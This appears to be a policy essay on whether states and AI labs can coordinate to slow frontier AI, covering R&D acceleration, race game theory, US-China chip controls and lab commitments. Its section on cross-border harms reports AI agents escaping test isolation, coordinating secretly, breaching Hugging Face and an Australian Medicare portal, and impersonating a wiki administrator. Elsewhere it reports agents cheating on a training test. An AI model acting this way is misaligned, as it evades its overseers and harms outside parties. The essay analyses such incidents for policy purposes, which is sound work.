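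Programming, one of the occupations that have adopted AI fastest, has a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said that AI tools had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Even these estimates may be too high, because experienced programmers in METR's trial of early-2025 tools worked more slowly with AI while believing that it sped them up. Newer models seem to speed such programmers up, according to METR (2026), although the trial method is no longer reliable.

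Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AGI would quickly reshape the military balance, since whole armed forces would have to change their equipment, training and command structures. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI could provide a wonder weapon, because a cyber agency with a few hundred staff could use a new model within weeks, even if hospitals and accountants were slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't quite the kind of act they meant, but the result makes their prediction seem less likely to hold.

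Nuclear weapons limit what even a very large lead in AI could achieve. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views about where the main danger lies. In it, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep critical systems off the network. A country with an overwhelming lead in AI would therefore still not dare to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

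Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival would soon be able to disarm it with a first strike might attack to prevent that. States could therefore benefit from talking about these weapons even if Fearon is right that nobody can build them.

### Whether a lead grows

A lab can use AI to do AI research before the rest of the economy adopts it. Its best model can write code and run experiments for the next model, which then does the same work better. In the extreme case, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. By September it estimated, from its own models' ratings, that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development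 under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no bottleneck to progress. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

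METR's central estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate also depends mainly on tasks that a program or another model can grade, where AI was already improving fastest.

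Readers can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it suggests that part of its lead consists of ideas that a rival could use if it learned them, which makes that part easier to lose than a lead in data centres.

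Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its filing to go public, Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

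METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also examined Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. A foreign government that relied on that version would have underestimated how fast a leading American lab was moving.

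OpenAI's figures suggest an even sharper acceleration. In pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed the 13 models in the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

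The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for that jump in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute all at once. A one-off catch-up like this would not continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small.

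Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards successful outputs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, made the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Broader measures of capability don't show OpenAI's sudden break either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

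The main theoretical objection is that research needs compute as well as researchers. An idea about training is worth little until someone has tested it, and the tests run on the same scarce chips as everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten while research compute stayed the same, progress would speed up by only about 3.5 times. A lab with more productive researchers therefore has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting the growth in experiment compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut his estimate, because experiment compute is separate from the compute used to train the final model.

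Direct tests of AI agents as researchers also give mixed results. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which people had already spent an estimated $250,000 worth of effort. The Decoder reports that the agents stayed competitive with people only up to budgets in the low thousands of dollars and sometimes cheated by switching off parts of the training just before the end. However, METR tested older models, and Anthropic's figures on its own staff are more favorable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the eightfold rise in code at the company that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

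Accelerating AI research can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose that two labs improve at speed *v*, with one *τ* months behind, so that the gap in capability is *v* × *τ*. If AI then doubles the leader's speed, and the follower gets equally good AI *τ* months later, the gap grows to 2*v* × *τ*. The follower is worse off in any contest at that point, though it is still only *τ* months behind. The delay grows only if the follower can't get the same speed-up from the same AI, perhaps because it lacks chips.

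Previous accelerations have spread quickly. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. OpenAI previewed its first such model in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released one four months later. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by roughly three months. That gap does not clearly indicate a runaway lead, but it does not account for models that labs have not released.

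### Harms that cross borders

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models. METR found in an investigation published in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information on how OpenAI scored the test.

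A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI was also slow to disclose a third case, in which its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the company apparently knew about this months before the news came out in September. From 26 May, the agents posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced the identical-looking Latin one. In a security evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute,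 agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

The delay in the Medicare case resembles the Soviet silence after Chernobyl, but other countries have less chance of discovering an AI incident themselves. Unlike a radiation leak, a well-disguised intrusion can go unnoticed or look like the work of any other hacker, so the victim may depend on the developer to report and explain it. In the Medicare case, the developer, OpenAI, was a private company in another country, so an incident channel between governments would have helped only if OpenAI had first told its own government.

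How states should coordinate depends on what caused the harm. In misuse, a person sets out to do damage and the AI helps, as in Mitre's "malicious mentor" example. Governments can respond by sharing intelligence, prosecuting offenders across borders and agreeing on safeguards for models and dangerous materials. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because once copies have crossed a border, no government can control them or their safeguards.

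In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody wanted, but its operators can still stop and correct it. The affected country needs prompt notice and enough technical detail to find the damage. States also have an interest in common rules for isolating agents during tests, as they do in rules for aircraft maintenance. Punishing every accident severely could make companies and governments slower to report the next one.

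Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot correct them. Warning other countries afterwards would be of limited use, so governments would have to agree beforehand on which systems not to build, or on how to shut down computers in several countries at once. The Hugging Face break-in partly fit this description, since the agents escaped their isolation and coordinated without their developer's knowledge, but OpenAI could still stop them and study the incident. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes faulty containment sound like rebellion. He is right about the word, but agents can do serious damage abroad without rebelling.

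The 2026 incidents show that one company's testing can affect people in other countries. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the direct damage in Australia was small and better-designed isolation might have prevented the other cases. Fearon thinks the most serious threat from AGI is that it could let small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons and undermine societies through mass subversion. A new pathogen would cross borders, but claims about how much AI would help someone make and release one are still largely forecasts.

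### What a country could do alone

A country can reduce some harms from abroad without a treaty by strengthening the systems an attacker has to get through. Australia, for example, could make its health portals harder to break into, which would also help against foreign spies and criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and favour it over trying to keep powerful AI out of everyone's hands. National law can also deal with many domestic harms from AI, including unsafe products, bad medical advice and discrimination by employers.

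Deterrence is another way for states to protect themselves. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state can prevent invasion by a rival with far better AI, without that rival's agreement. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on allies, as many already do. Deterrence also works poorly against untraceable attacks and does not prevent accidents.

The United States is the main exception to the claim that no country can protect itself alone. Because the strongest labs are American and the government has leverage over the chip supply, Washington could regulate most frontier AI development without other countries' agreement. If American labs stopped improving their models, their lead would last roughly three to nine months, based on estimates of how far China is behind. It might last somewhat longer, since Chinese labs would have no stronger American models to copy. That may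 be enough time to fix a security flaw, but probably not to solve a scientific problem that has resisted years of work.

Other governments have much less control. Australia can ban a product from its own market, but one of OpenAI's agents could break into an Australian computer even if OpenAI had no customers there. The European Union has more influence because companies want to sell there, though that helps less with a model that a lab uses only internally. No government can defend itself completely against a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, or against AI that has copied itself onto machines in many countries. The premise seems right for these dangers, if they are real.

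### Which premises rest on forecasts

Cross-border harm is the best supported of the four premises, at least for small-scale accidents. There is also good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading lab on tasks that are easy to grade. The claim that a lead will keep growing is a forecast, because the evidence for acceleration covers only about a year and doesn't show much about whether rivals are falling further behind. The claim about power is also partly a forecast. AI is already useful in cyber operations, but it has not yet had much visible effect on national productivity, and no army has used AGI yet. Whether a country can protect itself alone depends on the country and the type of harm.

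Forecasts are also changing quickly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, after METR's report on Anthropic, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. Only a few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters had forecast that even AGI would not arrive until around mid-century.

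The Medicare breach is reason enough for a government to want prompt warning when a foreign company's agents break into its health system, whether or not it takes a side in that dispute. A treaty that limits development is much harder to justify, because states would have to give up something valuable now to avoid a rival's lead, or a loss of control, that may never happen.

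## Why rival states find it hard to hold back

Two governments can agree that AI is becoming dangerous, wish that neither were building it so fast, and still carry on, because each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Game theorists have two standard models for this situation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Trust doesn't help, because a state would gain by racing even if it were certain its rival would hold back. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but are tempted to chase a passing hare.

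### How beliefs about danger change the game

An example with invented numbers shows how one game turns into the other. Two states can race towards much more capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets −0.5, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe. If both race, each gets 0.5, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens, each state loses *L* instead of getting these payoffs.

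A lone racer can therefore expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *L*. The other outcomes work the same way:

| Outcome for a state | Expected payoff | *L* = 3 | *L* = 6 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, rival holds | 0.9 − 0.1*L* | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| It holds, rival races | −0.45 − 0.1*L* | −0.75 | −1.05 | −1.45 |
| Both race | 0.4 − 0.2*L* | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

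If *L* is 3, each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.6 rather than 0.5) or races (−0.2 rather than −0.75). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get −0.2 each, although each would get 0.5 if both held back.

If *L* is 6, a state that races while its rival holds back gets only 0.3, so it does better by holding back too. If the rival races, racing still loses less. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. A state does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do the same.

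If *L* is 10, a state does better to hold back whether or not its rival races. Even if the rival races, a second racer would make the catastrophe more likely. The states' best choices change at *L* = 4 and again at *L* = 8.5.

Governments can also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one government accepts an *L* of 6 but thinks both risks are half as large, at 5% and 10%. Racing alone is then worth 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, and that government is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Its rival may see a stag hunt, but if the rival knows what the first government believes, it should expect a race and join in. Evidence of danger that convinces only one government may therefore not prevent a race.

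### Cutting corners to stay ahead

The illustration assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives the danger from how careful each competitor chooses to be. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

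Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain a lot by taking risks when *µ* is small, but skill matters more when *µ* is large.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. Suppose no team knows even its own capability, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the change only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

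The results for all three levels of knowledge are below, where *x* is the winner's capability and *Δ* is the gap between the two most capable teams.

| What each team knows | Winner's precautions (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
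| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

With two teams, *µ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, these formulas give no risk if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, the risk is 60% in the first case and 67% in the other two. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, the risk drops from 33% to 19% when each knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when both know each other's.

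Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough to be careful and still win.

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their chances. A team in that position is reluctant to take risks that could spoil a victory it might have had anyway, while a team that knows it is weak has less to lose. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and drops its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With low enmity and a small *µ*, though, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

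This isn't a reason for governments to keep inspectors out of labs. The model doesn't include agreements, and the danger it describes comes from knowing how capable rivals are, which is different from having proof that they are keeping their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The modelled race has one winner and one moment of danger, while real labs release new AI models every few months and can learn from accidents.

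### Promises that a leader cannot guarantee

The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes another obstacle to agreements between rivals. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some deal they both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which a state that expects to become stronger can't guarantee that it will keep the deal once it does.

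Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would do each side damage worth 1, and today each has a 50% chance of winning everything, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each. An equal split is worth 5 to each, so both should prefer it. But in a year one of them will have AI that raises its chance of winning a war to 90%. The weaker state could then expect 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 from fighting over the remaining nine years, so it could not credibly threaten war, and its rival could take everything. Even if the rival lets it have the whole first year's benefit, waiting is worth only 1 to the weaker state, while attacking now is worth 4. The rival would willingly promise an equal split for all ten years, but nothing would make it keep that promise.

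In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested one in October 1964. Israel did bomb an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. A government trying to stop a rival's AI programme might target data centres, power supplies or chip factories, perhaps through covert sabotage. Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent.

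States that have nuclear weapons are less tempted to launch a preventive attack. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a China that fell behind could still resist demands that threatened its survival, though it might have to give way on lesser matters, such as trade terms or disputed waters.

If the leading state pauses while safety research catches up, its rival can draw level, and the rival can't guarantee that it will stop there. Beijing could also reasonably wonder how long an American promise on AI would last, because American policy changes with administrations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the system.

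### How far ahead the United States is

Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Government testers have reached similar figures for 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, performed about as well overall as an American model released six months earlier, but in cyber tasks it matched one only four months older. UK AISI (2026) measured a gap in cyber capabilities of four to seven months between the best open-weight and closed models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber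 Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, well below the newest frontier models.

A lead of a few per cent can still take months to close. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October. In Epoch AI's (2026) index, where leading models score over 150, closed models have led open-weight ones by an average of 8 points since January. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and amounts to a lag of four months.

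A government considering a slowdown may need to know how far behind Chinese models would be if American labs slowed, rather than how far behind they are today. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) examine this in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate the capabilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The more China depends on American work, the longer the American lead would last in a slowdown. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

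A larger lead doesn't necessarily make a government more willing to stop. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute, and he wants the United States to pull further ahead. In the illustration above, a government that was sure of winning a two-way race would expect 1 from it instead of 0.5. If it also thought *L* was only 1, racing would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get if both held back, so it would have no reason to want an agreement.

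The race also has more than two teams. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Beijing would have to restrain all the Chinese companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, having that many teams would usually make the race more dangerous.

### Slowing the other side with chip controls

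The United States has mainly tried to slow China while its own labs carry on. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has repeatedly extended those restrictions. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China.

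A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts rented computing. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many would take more than 50 years to train Grok 4, so the rule also covers computing far below the scale of frontier training. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

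BIS (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole in existing restrictions. But the administration also wants good relations with Beijing. ABC News reports that Donald Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Despite chip controls, Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, though nobody knows how close they would be without the controls. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes part of the labs' progress to greater efficiency. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts doubt that this fully explains the progress.

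Chip controls could make the race safer or more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, as it roughly is for released models, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's precautions is *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between rivals. If the controls doubled America's lead, its labs could be twice as careful, but that benefit would disappear if the controls also doubled the enmity. Controls also make a freeze harder for China to accept, since it would be agreeing to stay behind a country that had deliberately held it back.

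### Chinese models inside American companies

China is competing to win users as well as to build the most capable model. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months.

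Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The chairs fear future dependence. They point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

They also argue that America's supposed six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their example is an open-weight model from Zhipu. An American lab reported that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this is weak evidence that the lead has collapsed. The more serious problem is that anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

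The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes industry experts who call the US lawmakers' investigation politically driven and a sign that Washington fears losing its technological dominance (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

Open-weight models may make the race less intense in one way, because a country that can download a model almost as good as the leader's has less to fear from coming second. But American labs that keep their best weights private don't give China that reassurance. The House chairs also want the United States to build its own open models, a remedy that would increase competition.

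### Whether there really is a race

US officials usually argue against slowing down on the grounds that China wouldn't slow down either. Vice-President J.D. Vance made this argument in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview, worrying that an American pause might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. China publicly stresses its right to develop. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for equal rights to develop and use AI and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. A columnist in Jewish World Review writes that the difficulty now is persuading Chinese officials "that AI safety is not another name for holding China back," rather than convincing China that the risks are serious.

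Some critics think this rivalry is partly self-fulfilling. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could itself start one and discourage cooperation on safety. In the stag hunt with *L* = 6, for example, both states would hold back if they trusted each other, but both race once each thinks the other is less than 56% likely to hold back. Speeches about winning can create that doubt even if neither government originally planned to race.

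During the Cold War, for example, many Americans around 1960 believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. The United States built hundreds, and the Soviet Union later built hundreds of its own.

There is also evidence that China's government is pursuing a different goal from the American labs. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That fits Ding's view that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was ASI, and Chinese labs have kept within months of the frontier. The companies are plainly racing, but it is less clear that Beijing is racing towards ASI. If the American government assumes that it is, this may help push Beijing into doing so.

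Mistrust between the US and Chinese governments is growing even as both increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. By September 2026 they had held no official AI talks since 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that the two countries could settle the matter in a "one-page document".

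### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries don't need trust to reach an agreement. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, thinks they only have to agree on a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI that evades human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They can still disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI.

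Wagman would have the two countries negotiate warning signs in advance. These might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in compute. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She accepts that perfect checking is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side finds it rational to comply.

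The earlier illustration shows how large the penalty for cheating must be. With *L* = 3, a state gains only 0.1 by racing while its rival holds back. If other countries had a 25% chance of catching a lone cheat and imposed a penalty worth 0.5, the expected penalty would be 0.125, and cheating would no longer pay. But each state would still want to race if it thought its rival was racing, so it would have to be about 96% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. With an expected penalty of 0.5, it would need to be only 58% sure. A pact can therefore work without goodwill, but only if each state is confident that the other will hold back, and small penalties don't create much of that confidence.

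Several of Wagman's warning signs are also hard to see from outside. METR needed weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate just the first. The United States and China would have to give each other, or someone they both accepted, at least that much access. Penalties would also be hard to impose, because few countries could afford to cut off trade with either one.

Brookings recommends almost the opposite order: regular exchanges between technical experts first, and talks about limits on models only after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. That is probably easier to start, since neither government has to give anything up. It is also slow. If the dialogue took two years to restore trust, it would last several times as long as the current American lead.

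## Coordination among AI companies

Unlike rival states, rival companies have a government above them that can enforce their promises. Congress could limit how fast American labs improve their models, but it has not done so. The labs have instead made voluntary promises, and competition law restricts what they can promise each other.

Labs compete for customers, capital and staff, and investors currently reward speed. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A lab with such a valuation to justify can't easily tell shareholders that its next model will be late. Still, losing to another lab is less frightening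 than losing to a foreign army, so enmity should be lower between labs than between states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity makes a race safer.

Labs also know more about their models than governments do, including when something is going wrong. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

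### Promises and what became of them

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it has never invoked the clause.

Fifteen leading American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). President Biden built on those commitments with an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

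Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to define the point at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. About a dozen companies published frameworks. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, missed the deadline. Each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had reached them, and none faced a penalty for breaking its commitments.

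Some companies then loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. The same argument applied in 2023, but stopping had become far more expensive by 2026.

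In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not name a test result or event that would convince him of this.

### "We stop if others stop"

A lab that won't pause AI development alone can still promise to pause if the others do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer in Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In July, senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a signed statement, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

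Conditional promises are attractive because a lab that makes one doesn't have to do anything if its rivals carry on, so it doesn't risk losing customers to them. But if three labs each promise to stop training models once the other two have stopped, none of them has to stop first, and all three could keep their word for years without slowing down. To avoid this, they need a common starting date, or an agreement that takes effect automatically when the last lab signs.

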